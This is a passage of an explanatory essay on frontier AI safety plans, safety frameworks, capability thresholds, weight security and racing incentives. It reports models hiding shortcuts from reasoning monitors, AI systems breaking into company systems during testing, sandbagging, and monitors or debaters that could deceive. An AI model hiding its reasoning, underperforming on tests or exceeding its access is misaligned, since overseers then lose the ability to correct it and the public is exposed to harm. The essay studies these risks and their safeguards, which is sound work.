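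The areas overlap, and Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they don't cover every risk. The definitions of misuse and misalignment leave an important gap because both involve harm that the developer did not intend. If the head of an AI company used its AGI to rig an election, the system would be doing what its developer wanted. The harm wouldn't be structural either, because one person could have prevented it by behaving differently. In its Charter, OpenAI opposes undue concentration of power with this kind of abuse in mind.

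### Assumptions about progress

Shah and colleagues base their plan on five assumptions:

1. Developers will continue to improve AI mainly through learning and search, with more computing power, more data and better algorithms.
2. AI will not stop improving when it reaches human level.
3. Nobody knows when very capable AI will arrive, but it could plausibly be by 2030.
4. AI that does research could speed up the development of better AI.
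5. General capabilities will not make large, sudden jumps relative to the computing power, data and research effort that go into them.

Because of the third assumption, they favour "anytime" methods, which a developer could add to its current training process at short notice. They leave aside more theoretical work that might give stronger guarantees but might not be ready in time.

The first three assumptions look sound so far. In 2025, the paper's main examples of superhuman AI came from board games, a quiz show and protein structures. By September 2026, according to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026), about 10,000 OpenAI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, in 88 hours.

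The fourth assumption has some mathematics behind it. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, and suppose that AI does all the research with a fixed amount of computing power. In the growth model that Shah and colleagues use, efficiency then changes at the rate

dA/dt = k × A^(1 + λ − β)

where k is a constant, λ measures how much extra research effort speeds up progress, and β measures how much harder it becomes to find new ideas. If λ is greater than β, each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the last and progress runs away. If it is smaller, progress slows down. With β at 1, for example, each doubling would take about 13% less time than the one before if λ were 1.2, and about 13% more if λ were 0.83.

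The best data the paper cites come from computer chess and give a ratio of λ to β of 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. This suggests a slowdown, but the ratio could easily be above 1. The model is very simple. It leaves out the computing power that experiments need, which makes runaway progress look too likely, and it holds the total supply of computing power fixed, which makes runaway progress look too unlikely.

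Evidence from 2026 suggests that AI development is accelerating, but does not yet show runaway acceleration. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. But in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. One model achieved 15% of the human method's gain and the other achieved 2%.

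The fifth assumption, continuity, matters most for the plan as a whole because it allows a developer to prepare for the next few generations of models and leave more distant dangers until later. The plan can still work if surprises occur, as long as they are not too large, too frequent or too general. Shah and colleagues cite a study that predicted a model's average performance on 17 tasks to within one percentage point, using a twentieth of that model's computing power. Performance on individual tasks is less predictable.

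Progress since then has been fast but fairly smooth. The best score on Epoch AI's index of general capability had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 beat the previous record by five points, according to *The Epoch Brief* (2026). That is about four months' progress at the earlier rate. These scores test the assumption only indirectly, because it is about jumps relative to inputs, which developers often keep secret.

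Shah and colleagues also describe how continuity could fail after a model's release. If someone outside the company found a much better way of using the model, many people could suddenly gain access to abilities that nobody had tested for safety. GPT-6 Astra scored much higher on ARC-AGI-3 with different testing software, which suggests that this concern is realistic.

### Restricting dangerous capabilities

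The proposed defences ranged from routine practice to hopes for future research. This was roughly their status when the paper came out in April 2025:

| Method | Status in April 2025 | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Testing for dangerous capabilities | In use | Weak testing can miss an ability |
| Training models to refuse harmful requests | In use | Users find ways around it |
| Removing dangerous knowledge from a model | Research aim | The knowledge often comes back with a little retraining |
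| Training on human ratings | In use | People can't rate work they don't understand |
| Debate between AI systems | Research aim | A dishonest debater may be able to win |
| Training on inputs that cause failures | In use, but incomplete | Nobody can find all such inputs |
| Monitoring | In early use against misuse, and under study for misalignment | The monitor may be unreliable or misaligned |
| Interpretability | Mostly a research aim | Results are not yet reliable enough |

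Shah and colleagues would address misuse by first working out how an attacker could cause severe harm and which AI abilities would make a significant difference. Developers would then test for those abilities. They can't ask an amateur to build a biological weapon, so they use substitutes, such as questions about laboratory methods or trials that compare people's performance with and without AI. A low score is reassuring only if the testers tried hard enough to bring out the model's abilities. In one case, better tools and prompting improved results on a cybersecurity benchmark by up to 20 times.

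If a model has a dangerous ability, the developer can train it to refuse certain requests, watch for suspicious use, and give full access only to people whose identity and purpose it has checked. The developer must also prevent theft of the model, because a thief could retrain it to stop refusing. Testers then try to break these defences. Shah and colleagues would give the testers advantages, such as full knowledge of how the defences work, because real attackers might spend far more time trying.

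In 2025, developers could still argue that a model was safe because it couldn't cause severe harm even if it tried. Shah and colleagues expected that this argument might soon stop working for misalignment, and it has since become harder to make about cyberattacks. In September 2026, Google confirmed that one of its models had entered real companies' systems during testing, as The Indian Express reported in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*. The incident fell far short of severe harm as the paper defines it, but it makes the other defences more important.

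### Overseeing work that people can't judge

To train a model to behave well, a developer has to be able to tell good behaviour from bad. This becomes difficult when the model knows more than the people checking it. Shah and colleagues propose "amplified oversight", which means using AI to help people judge AI. For example, lawyers might need weeks to check a contract of several thousand pages, but if a second AI system flags a clause as faulty, they can check that clause in minutes.

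Debate extends this idea. Two copies of a model try to find flaws in each other's answers, and a human judge decides who is right. The judge follows only one line of argument, but each debater has to be ready to defend any part of its answer. In theory, this lets a judge with limited time settle far harder problems than they could check alone.

Debate works only if lying is harder than exposing a lie, which may not be true. A dishonest debater could offer a 100-step argument with one false step, and even the honest debater might not know which step is false. Guessing would find it only 1% of the time. Experiments up to 2025 had mixed results. In one study, debate helped judges when the debaters were skilled humans but not when they were GPT-4. In another, training models to debate improved judges' accuracy by about 4%. Shah and colleagues still planned to focus most heavily on debate, largely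 because of its theoretical advantages.

Even with good oversight during training, a model may still misbehave in situations the training never covered. In robust training, developers find inputs that make a model misbehave, train it to handle them properly, and repeat. This helps, but the record in image recognition is discouraging. Researchers have written more than 9,000 papers on making image classifiers robust, and attackers with full access to a classifier can still fool it easily.

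Interpretability researchers try to understand the computations inside a model. Their work could reveal a model that behaves well only because it recognises a test. In some experiments, simple detectors called probes can identify lies from a model's internal activity with at least 95% accuracy. But when lies are rare, most of the answers a probe flags may be honest. If one answer in 1,000 is a lie and a probe wrongly flags 5% of honest answers, it will raise about 50 false alarms for every lie it catches. Shah and colleagues say that interpretability is far from reliable enough to certify that a model is safe.

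They therefore want defences that would work even if a model is misaligned. They suggest treating the model like an employee who might be disloyal, with limited access and constant monitoring. A monitor that takes little compute would check everything and pass suspicious cases to a better one. If a model took a million actions a day and each monitor flagged 1% of what it checked, people would have only 100 cases a day to read, but they would never see anything the first monitor missed. The monitor might also be misaligned and deliberately let bad behaviour through, so the developer should test it with planted examples.

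Google DeepMind warned against carelessly using a monitor's verdicts in training, because the model might learn to hide bad behaviour instead of stopping it. This warning has proved well founded. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026) describes a training run that accidentally penalised a model for what it wrote in its reasoning about shortcuts. The shortcuts it discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

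### Why structural risks get so little attention

Shah and colleagues devote about a page to structural risks, such as growing inequality, more durable dictatorships, and AI gradually taking over political and economic responsibilities. They propose no specific remedies because each problem needs its own solution, often involving new norms or institutions that a developer can't create alone. People may also disagree about what counts as a solution, which makes choosing one a political question. They say governance is at least as important as the technical work.

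The paper also excludes mistakes, because ordinary safety engineering has made severe harm from human error very unlikely, and Shah and colleagues expect it to work for AI too. They make exceptions for military uses and for AI research that produces a dangerous technology without anyone realising.

Other researchers divide the risks differently. Critch and Krueger, for example, treat relations between many people and many AI systems as part of alignment. Kulveit and others warn of "gradual disempowerment", in which people slowly lose influence as AI takes over their roles. This could happen even if no user is malicious and every AI system does what its user wants, so the methods above could all succeed without preventing it.

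A technical paper can reasonably leave political institutions to others. But Google also decides how fast to release its models and which jobs to help customers automate. Those decisions contribute to structural risks, and Google could make commitments about them without waiting for new institutions.

### What the scheme requires of anyone

The scheme sorts problems well but does badly on the five-part test. Its plan for misuse comes closest to passing, because it has a trigger (a dangerous capability), a required action (adding safeguards), and a measure (the results of tests and attempted attacks). However, the paper doesn't set the thresholds or the required strength of the safeguards. For misalignment, it describes many useful methods but no point at which a developer must have them working, and it has no requirements for structural risks.

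The paper also doesn't name anyone who must decide whether the defences are good enough. Dragan and colleagues mention an internal AGI Safety Council, which makes recommendations. Outside partners may test the defences, but Google DeepMind doesn't have to invite them, and there is no penalty for ignoring what they find. Google DeepMind hasn't promised to continue with debate either.

This is partly because the paper was never meant to be a set of rules. Samuel Albanie, one of its co-authors, described it as a technical research agenda in episode 45 of the podcast AXRP (Filan, 2025). Turning it into rules would mean adding figures and names. For instance, Google DeepMind could promise not to let a model act as a fully autonomous agent, even inside the company, until its monitors had caught at least 198 of 200 harmful actions planted by outside testers. So far it has come closest to such rules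 on misuse, through its Frontier Safety Framework, which ties safeguards to specific capability thresholds.

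## How does a safety framework turn a risk into a rule?

Safety frameworks such as Google DeepMind's are based on if-then commitments. A developer promises to have stated safeguards in place, or to stop work, if a model reaches a capability threshold, which is a level of ability at which it could cause severe harm without extra protection. People who disagree about whether AI will ever help a novice make a weapon can still agree on what a developer should do if it does.

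METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of a safety framework in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve companies had published one by December 2025, and twenty had promised to.

### Six steps from a danger to a duty

The companies use different vocabulary, but they go through roughly the same steps:

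1. The developer describes how harm could occur. For biological weapons, specialists work out who might attempt an attack, what stops them today, and which of those obstacles a model could remove.
2. It sets a threshold, which is the least ability that would make severe harm much more likely.
3. It tests its models for that ability, leaving a margin so that the warning comes early.
4. It fixes the safeguards that a model at the threshold needs, both against misuse and against theft.
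5. Somebody decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.
6. After release, the developer watches for misuse and for new ways around the safeguards, and repeats the earlier steps if necessary.

The margin matters because models keep improving between tests. Anthropic's 2023 policy required it to test after every fourfold increase in effective computing power (a measure that also counts better algorithms) and to set the warning level a factor of six below the danger level. A model just below the warning level at one test could grow fourfold before the next and still be a factor of 1.5 below the danger level.

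This arithmetic requires a good forecast of how ability grows with computing power. In its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) admits that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold margin and had used rough predictions instead. Abilities can also improve quickly. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* reports that the company's models went from scoring 27% on a type of hacking exercise in August 2025 to 76% that November. OpenAI responded by planning as though each new model could reach its High threshold for cybersecurity.

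Google DeepMind builds in a margin with "alert thresholds", which are meant to signal that a model may reach the danger level before its next full assessment. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company can respond to an alert by adding safeguards, or by moving the alert threshold if it judges that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the danger level. Moving the threshold makes sense after a false alarm, but the document gives no figures for these thresholds, so an outsider couldn't tell whether the company moved one because the alarm was false or because it was inconvenient.

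The decision in step 5 also depends on other companies. If an equally capable model with weak safeguards is already public, Google DeepMind may count the extra risk from releasing its own as low. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a similar clause with more conditions. OpenAI must confirm that a rival has released such a model, judge that relaxing its own safeguards won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and stay more protective than the rival. The reasoning holds for each company individually, but it lets the least careful developer weaken the standard for everyone.

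### Biological weapons in three frameworks

Anthropic modelled its original AI Safety Levels (ASLs) on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. ASL-1 was for systems with no meaningful catastrophic risk, such as a chess program. ASL-2 was for models with early signs of dangerous abilities that were not yet useful in practice, for instance because their instructions were unreliable or no better than what a search engine could find. ASL-3 was for models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or that showed a low level of autonomy. Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 before training ASL-3 models.

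In October 2024, Anthropic redefined "ASL-3" as a set of safeguards, with separate capability thresholds to determine when a model needed them. The table uses the 2025 wording of those thresholds, from before Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Of these, OpenAI's thresholds cover only chemical and biological weapons.

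| Framework | Level | What the model can do | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 | CBRN-3 | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use such a weapon | ASL-3 safeguards |
| Anthropic, version 2.2 | CBRN-4 | Substantially help a moderately resourced state programme | Safeguards beyond ASL-3 |
| OpenAI, version 2 | High | Give novices meaningful help to create a known threat | Security controls during development, and safeguards against misuse before release |
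| OpenAI, version 2 | Critical | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole process without human help | Halt development until OpenAI has specified good enough safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | Tracked | Help people with low to medium resources, creating a material risk of "significant" harm | Assessment and safeguards in proportion to the risk |
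| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | Critical | Help the same people enough to add expected harm on a "severe" scale | Stronger security and a safety case |

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Google DeepMind requires one only at its critical levels. It added the tracked levels in April 2026 to deal with lesser dangers sooner.

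OpenAI measures how much more a model helps than the tools available in 2021. Suppose novices had a 2% chance of succeeding at a dangerous task in 2021, and each of five new models raises it by three percentage points. The fifth model is 15 points above the 2021 baseline but only three above its predecessor, so a company that kept updating its baseline might never judge a model dangerous. Google DeepMind's critical level also uses a fixed baseline, a world without generative AI. But the company can take rival models into account when deciding whether to release a model, which partly undoes the benefit of a fixed baseline.

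The phrase "expected harm at severe scale" is ambiguous. Suppose a model raises the yearly chance of an attack that kills 10,000 people from 0.1% to 0.3%. The attack would be severe, but expected deaths would rise by only 20 a year. The model may have crossed the threshold if "severe" describes the attack, but probably hasn't if it describes the expected harm. OpenAI is clearer here because it defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

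Meta's original Frontier AI Framework started with catastrophic outcomes. Meta listed them, wrote scenarios that could lead to them, and asked how far a model would "uniquely enable" each scenario. In April 2026, Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) announced a replacement, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. It covers chemical and biological risks, cybersecurity, and loss of control, which was not among the original's risk areas. According to Singhal's *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026), Meta renamed it the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework with version 2.1 in October 2026.

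### Acting before the answer is clear

Test results are often inconclusive near a threshold. Suppose a developer considers a model dangerous if it raises novices' success at a harmless laboratory exercise by 20 percentage points. The developer gives 40 novices the model and another 40 only a search engine. Ten succeed with the model and four without it, a difference of 15 points. With groups this small, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −1 to 31 points, so the developer can't tell from this trial whether the model is over the threshold.

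If tests don't settle whether a model has crossed the threshold, what the developer must do depends on the burden of proof. A developer that promised to add safeguards once tests show that the model has crossed it can release the model as it is, but one that promised to add them unless tests rule that out must add them.

Anthropic had chosen the stricter rule, and it applied that rule on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards. In its announcement, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, the company said it had not established whether the model had crossed the CBRN-3 threshold, but could not clearly rule this out, as it had been able to do for every earlier model. It did rule out a need for ASL-4, and kept Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released the same day, at ASL-2.

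Anthropic had outlined plans for these safeguards the previous October. Classifiers, which are models trained to spot dangerous content, would screen prompts and answers in real time. Slower, more thorough monitoring would follow, and staff would quickly fix any weaknesses users found. Vetted partners could get adjusted access for work such as safety testing.

This was a good use of the rule. Activating the standard unnecessarily would have cost Anthropic some money and blocked some legitimate questions about biology, but releasing the model without safeguards it needed could have been far worse. However, Anthropic had also made the standard easier to meet on 14 May, eight days before the activation. In a revision it called minor, it changed a footnote so that ASL-3 security no longer had to withstand sophisticated insiders. Until then, the only insiders exempted from that requirement were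 highly sophisticated ones working for a state.

In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI paused any work on Astra that didn't meet new security requirements and began monitoring all uses of the model as an agent. On 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that the model did meet the threshold.

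OpenAI released Astra two days later, with what the company's *Safety overview* (2026) calls significantly strengthened protections. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that its limits would also prevent some legitimate work by agencies and businesses to repair their own weaknesses.

### Protecting the weights

METR finds that 11 of the 12 safety frameworks cover the security of a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it behaves, but none of the seven lists of principles compared earlier gives theft its own heading. Nine of the frameworks have capability thresholds.

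Weight security is a separate dimension partly because a theft undoes most other safeguards and is permanent. A developer can ban a customer or repair a classifier, but it can't recall stolen weights. Security also has to start earlier than safeguards against misuse, because a thief can take a model before it has any users. OpenAI therefore requires security controls during development for models at its High level.

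Google DeepMind uses RAND's scale of security levels, on which each higher level should withstand a stronger attacker. For dangerous abilities in biology, cyberattack and manipulation, it recommends "Security Level 2+", which is RAND's second level plus measures such as background checks, teams that look for disloyal staff, and a round-the-clock search for intruders. The company recommends level 3 for a model that has substantially accelerated AI research and level 4 for one that could, at a similar cost, replace any of Google's teams working on AI capabilities. A thief could use such a model to build more powerful ones.

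The company stops at 2+ for biological weapons because it believes the people who would gain most from the model probably lack the skill to steal it. But a skilled criminal group might steal the weights and sell them to people who couldn't, or post them online. For cyberattack, the company accepts that well-resourced states might want the model, but argues that automated defence could limit the damage and that higher security would hold back innovation too much.

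These levels are hard to check because Google DeepMind adopts RAND's security goals but not its list of concrete measures. RAND itself warns against treating that list as a compliance standard. The company can also accept a lower level if rivals protect similar models no better, or if it thinks the benefits of releasing the weights outweigh the risks. It argues, fairly, that one company's security achieves little if others leave equally dangerous models poorly protected.

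### Why AI research and misalignment are harder

A misuse threshold usually specifies a kind of person, a task and a baseline, so testers can run a controlled trial. A threshold for AI research has no control group, because nobody can run the same company through the same year both with and without its models.

A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for AI self-improvement if its effect, measured against how the company's researchers worked in 2024, equals giving each of them a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. The Critical threshold is fully automated AI research. Signs of this would be a superhuman AI research scientist, or leaps between model generations that take a fifth of the time they took in 2024, for example four weeks, sustained for several months. OpenAI rightly calls the second sign a lagging indicator. If it took three months to confirm the new pace, the company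 would already have gone through about three generations of models.

Google DeepMind's lower threshold for AI research has the same drawback, because a model reaches it only after it has been used to accelerate progress substantially. However, the company can use its own rate of progress as evidence, though outsiders can't see most of it. It can do this because few outsiders are likely to put more effort into AI research than Google does, whereas attackers may try harder than a developer's own testers to bring out a dangerous ability in cyberattack or biology.

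A threshold can even leave unclear what should be measured. In 2026, Anthropic described one threshold as AI compressing two years of progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling researchers' productivity or doubling the rate at which AI improves, and in April Anthropic clarified that it meant the rate of improvement. The two can differ a lot. If researchers write code twice as fast but wait just as long for experiments to run, progress speeds up by much less than a factor of two.

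In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold based on automating entry-level AI research, but admitted that ruling this out was increasingly difficult and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It still published a report on the model's risk of sabotage, because it had already promised such reports for its more capable models whether or not they crossed the threshold.

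To assess the risk of misalignment, a developer has to know what a model tends to do as well as what it can do, because a model may be able to disable a monitor but never try to. Google DeepMind's tracked level for misalignment applies when a model is so aware of its situation, and so good at getting round basic oversight, that the company "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a member of the research organisation GovAI, calls this wording notably vague. It describes the level as arguably the most important one to get right, and criticises the company for not specifying which tests would show that a model has reached it.

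The safeguards are harder too, because a model's refusals offer no protection if the model itself is the source of the risk. OpenAI lists five arguments a developer could make for a model's safety: the model can't act autonomously, it has good values, it follows instructions, effective oversight would catch it, or it has no means of causing harm. The first argument gets weaker as models become more capable. The claims about values and instructions are difficult to verify, and cutting off a model's means of acting makes it less useful.

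OpenAI has not set High or Critical thresholds for several abilities related to misalignment. It puts them in "Research Categories", for risks that it can't yet measure well enough or that mainly weaken other safeguards. These abilities include long-range autonomy (acting for long periods without human direction), undermining safeguards, and "sandbagging", in which a model performs worse in safety tests than in real use. If a model has long-range autonomy and is at High or above in another area, OpenAI may require a separate report on safeguards against misalignment.

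Checks before release can also come too late for a model that does AI research inside the company. In *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced that Google DeepMind would extend its safety cases to large internal deployments of models with advanced AI research abilities. Version 3.1 of the framework applies this to "high-risk" internal use. However, the company doesn't have to find its safeguards for using the model acceptable before it continues training. Only the security requirement covers further development.

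### Three objections and the companies' replies

Many thresholds depend on words such as "substantially" and "meaningful". The GovAI commentary notes that Google DeepMind's two levels for CBRN weapons differ only in whether the harm is "significant" or "severe", and that the framework doesn't explain how to tell these apart in practice. Google DeepMind says in the framework that its assessments will often be partly subjective because the science is young. Microsoft defends qualitative thresholds as more flexible. xAI and Magic rely more on benchmark scores, which are exact but may be poor measures of the danger itself.

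The companies are right that no single score can define a dangerous model, but they could be more open about the scores they do use. OpenAI, for example, decides in advance what result on its automated tests would indicate that a model may have crossed a threshold, but the Preparedness Framework doesn't include those figures. If OpenAI published them, outsiders could at least see when it overruled its own tests.

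A second objection is that the frameworks cover fixed lists of known risks. OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what existing tools allow, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. A danger that nobody can measure yet therefore gets less attention, and a slow loss of human influence might fail the last condition. Companies also choose different risks. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from its list, saying it often needs society-wide solutions. Five months later, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own.

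The companies reply that their lists change. OpenAI studies its Research Categories so that it can promote them if necessary. Google DeepMind reviews its framework at least once a year and published four versions in the 23 months to April 2026. This answers the charge that the lists are fixed, but Singhal's deeper objection is that the company whose conduct is in question decides which risks society should tolerate, since it chooses the risks, sets the thresholds and judges its own safeguards. Singhal accepts that the safeguards may be useful and leaves open how well they work.

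The third objection, that tests miss abilities, has the most evidence. In 2024, Anthropic found that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting a model make several attempts and keeping the best one. If a model succeeds in 10% of attempts, someone who can recognise a success has a 65% chance of getting at least one success in ten attempts. Anthropic still thought it unlikely that it had seriously underestimated its models.

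OpenAI made a more serious misjudgement in 2026. During testing, one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had not been monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

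OpenAI's framework treats any single round of tests as a lower bound on a model's ability, and its testers use versions of the model that rarely refuse requests and give them the best tools available. After the breach, OpenAI added protection that depends less on those tests. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes detectors that inspect a model's internal activity at every step and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The system adds about 20% to the computing needed for the activity it monitors.

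The monitoring covers all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all tests in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. OpenAI still has to judge which models are that capable, but it no longer has to predict which of them will misbehave. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) goes further, arguing that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run of this kind.

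### Testing one threshold

OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity is a good subject for the five-part test because the company has had to use it.

| Question | Written rule | What happened with Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The model can find and exploit unknown flaws in "many" well-protected critical systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack from a general goal | OpenAI acted when it couldn't rule this out |
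| Required action | Halt development until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard | OpenAI paused the work that fell short of its new controls and continued some of the rest |
| Measure | None, because the standard did not yet exist | In August, OpenAI listed its new controls but no pass marks |
| Decider and checker | Company leaders decide on the advice of an internal group, and a board committee oversees them | OpenAI also planned tests with government agencies and selected safety organisations |
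| Consequence | Internal "corrective action" | OpenAI began to rewrite the framework |

The trigger is better than most, although outsiders can't test an unreleased model and "many" could mean five systems or 500. The required action looks strict but depends on a standard that OpenAI hadn't yet written. One could argue that its new controls were that standard, so work that met them could continue, or that a list of controls isn't a standard and all development of Astra should have stopped. The framework doesn't explain how to settle this.

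OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. On 18 August 2026 it was still planning the new version, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that most of the existing text dated from 2023. Two weeks later, the company classified Astra as Critical. Singhal's paper, which cites an OpenAI post from 18 November, still refers to the April 2025 version.

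The consequence is the weakest part, since OpenAI investigates its own breaches and can rewrite the rule. California's frontier AI law now requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish under it. But OpenAI has published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how it meets such laws, and says the Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond them. It is therefore unclear whether California could enforce the Preparedness Framework's promise to halt.

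## Can a company commit itself to stop or slow down?

Safety frameworks only work if a developer is willing to halt when its safeguards aren't ready. A developer loses a lot by halting, and how much depends on what its rivals do in the meantime. Unlike most other dimensions, then, pace is not something a developer can settle alone.

### Why waiting alone rarely pays

Suppose developers A and B each have a powerful new model and must choose between waiting six months for better safeguards and proceeding now. The market is worth 100 units. If they make the same choice, they get half each. If only one waits, it gets 20 and the other gets 80. A disaster would cost each developer 200, and its probability is 5% if both wait, 15% if one proceeds and 20% if both do.

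If both wait, each can expect 50 − (0.05 × 200) = 40. The other results are calculated the same way. A's result comes first in each cell.

| | B waits | B proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 40, 40 | −10, 50 |
| **A proceeds** | 50, −10 | 10, 10 |

Each developer would rather have both wait than have both proceed. But A does better by proceeding whatever B does. It gets 50 instead of 40 if B waits, and 10 instead of −10 if B proceeds. B is in the same position, so both proceed and each gets 10. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

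Each developer's best choice depends on L, the loss from a disaster. If B waits, A gains by proceeding only if 80 − 0.15L is more than 50 − 0.05L, which requires L to be below 300. If B proceeds, A gains by also proceeding only if L is below 600. Between 300 and 600, each developer does best by matching the other. At 400, for example, A should wait if it thinks B is more likely than not to wait. Above 600, A should wait even if B proceeds.

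When L is below 300, a promise to wait is likely to fail unless breaking it brings a penalty. Between 300 and 600, reliable information about the other developer may be enough. Real developers disagree about the size of L, and they count mainly the losses they would bear themselves. The public could lose far more, so it might want both developers to wait even when neither has a selfish reason to.

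### Two OpenAI promises that point in opposite directions

In its Charter, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. This stop clause would end a race by removing one of the competitors. OpenAI planned to settle the details case by case, and suggested that a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

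OpenAI alone would judge whether the other project deserved help and how close it was. Someone who thinks Anthropic is responsible and within two years of AGI could argue that OpenAI should already be helping it. OpenAI could reply that Anthropic is further away, that its values are wrong, or that AGI means something else. Altman left the clause out of the April 2026 principles without formally withdrawing it.

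The Preparedness Framework, by contrast, lets OpenAI relax its safeguards in response to a careless rival, on the conditions described earlier. Staying more protective than the rival is easy if the rival is very lax. If the rival blocks 40% of dangerous requests, blocking 50% would be enough. The condition that overall risk must not rise meaningfully restricts OpenAI more, but OpenAI also judges whether that condition is met.

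The argument for this provision is also weaker during development. OpenAI requires safeguards for a model at the Critical level before release and "irrespective of deployment plans". A rival's public model might make it pointless to withhold the same ability from customers, but it wouldn't make an unreleased model any less likely to break out of OpenAI's test environment.

### How Anthropic rewrote its policy

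Anthropic had made the best-known promise to stop. Under its original Responsible Scaling Policy, it would pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place in time. But the policy always had an escape clause, which Williams and Freund of GovAI trace in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In 2023 it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. The broader 2024 version allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed or was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then also press the US government to act.

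Anthropic dropped the promise on 24 February 2026, with version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). A table in the new policy lists what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do in one column, and what it thinks the whole industry should do in the other. Anthropic doesn't promise to follow the second column on its own.

Anthropic's own commitments can differ greatly from its recommendations for the industry. For AI systems that might help well-resourced groups develop new biological weapons, Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as its existing ASL-3 safeguards, across more kinds of use. It recommends that the industry make a strong argument that these systems would not make even such groups significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. That would probably require security at about RAND's level 4, which Anthropic had previously treated as part of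 its own future obligations.

Anthropic also added two kinds of document. The first, a Frontier Safety Roadmap, sets public goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. One goal is for Anthropic's own testers to become better at bypassing its safeguards than all its bug bounty participants combined. Anthropic promises to report whether it meets the goals but calls them "not hard commitments". It says it will try not to weaken a goal just because it can't achieve it.

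Anthropic's Risk Reports, due every three to six months, assess the danger from its public models and from some that it uses only internally. They must explain why Anthropic believes the benefits justify the risks. If the industry's overall risk is high and Anthropic relies on the argument that its own models add little to it, the report must compare Anthropic with its competitors and describe what it has done to warn the public and seek regulation. If that argument plays a major part in a decision to proceed, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. Otherwise, the chief executive and the official responsible for the policy can approve it.

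### When competitors could make Anthropic wait

An appendix keeps a limited version of the old promise. The version in force since 8 July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* 3.4 (2026), describes three situations:

- Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It must then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
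- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of this kind. It must then delay until it matches or exceeds their overall efforts to reduce risk.
- A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost. Anthropic must make a significant effort to match it, but doesn't have to delay anything.

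The appendix requires no delay when several companies are close together and at least one is careless, which is the case that worries people most. The second situation is also hard to establish. With five competitors, Anthropic could be 90% sure about each of them independently and still be only 59% sure about all five. In the first situation, the delay can end because a rival has caught up, even if the model is no safer.

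Anthropic has repeatedly revised its technical definition of "highly capable." A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It also qualifies if AI has plausibly doubled the rate of AI progress and even greater acceleration seems likely. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a year, a ninefold gain overall. Doubling that rate would mean an 81-fold gain, or two years' progress in one.

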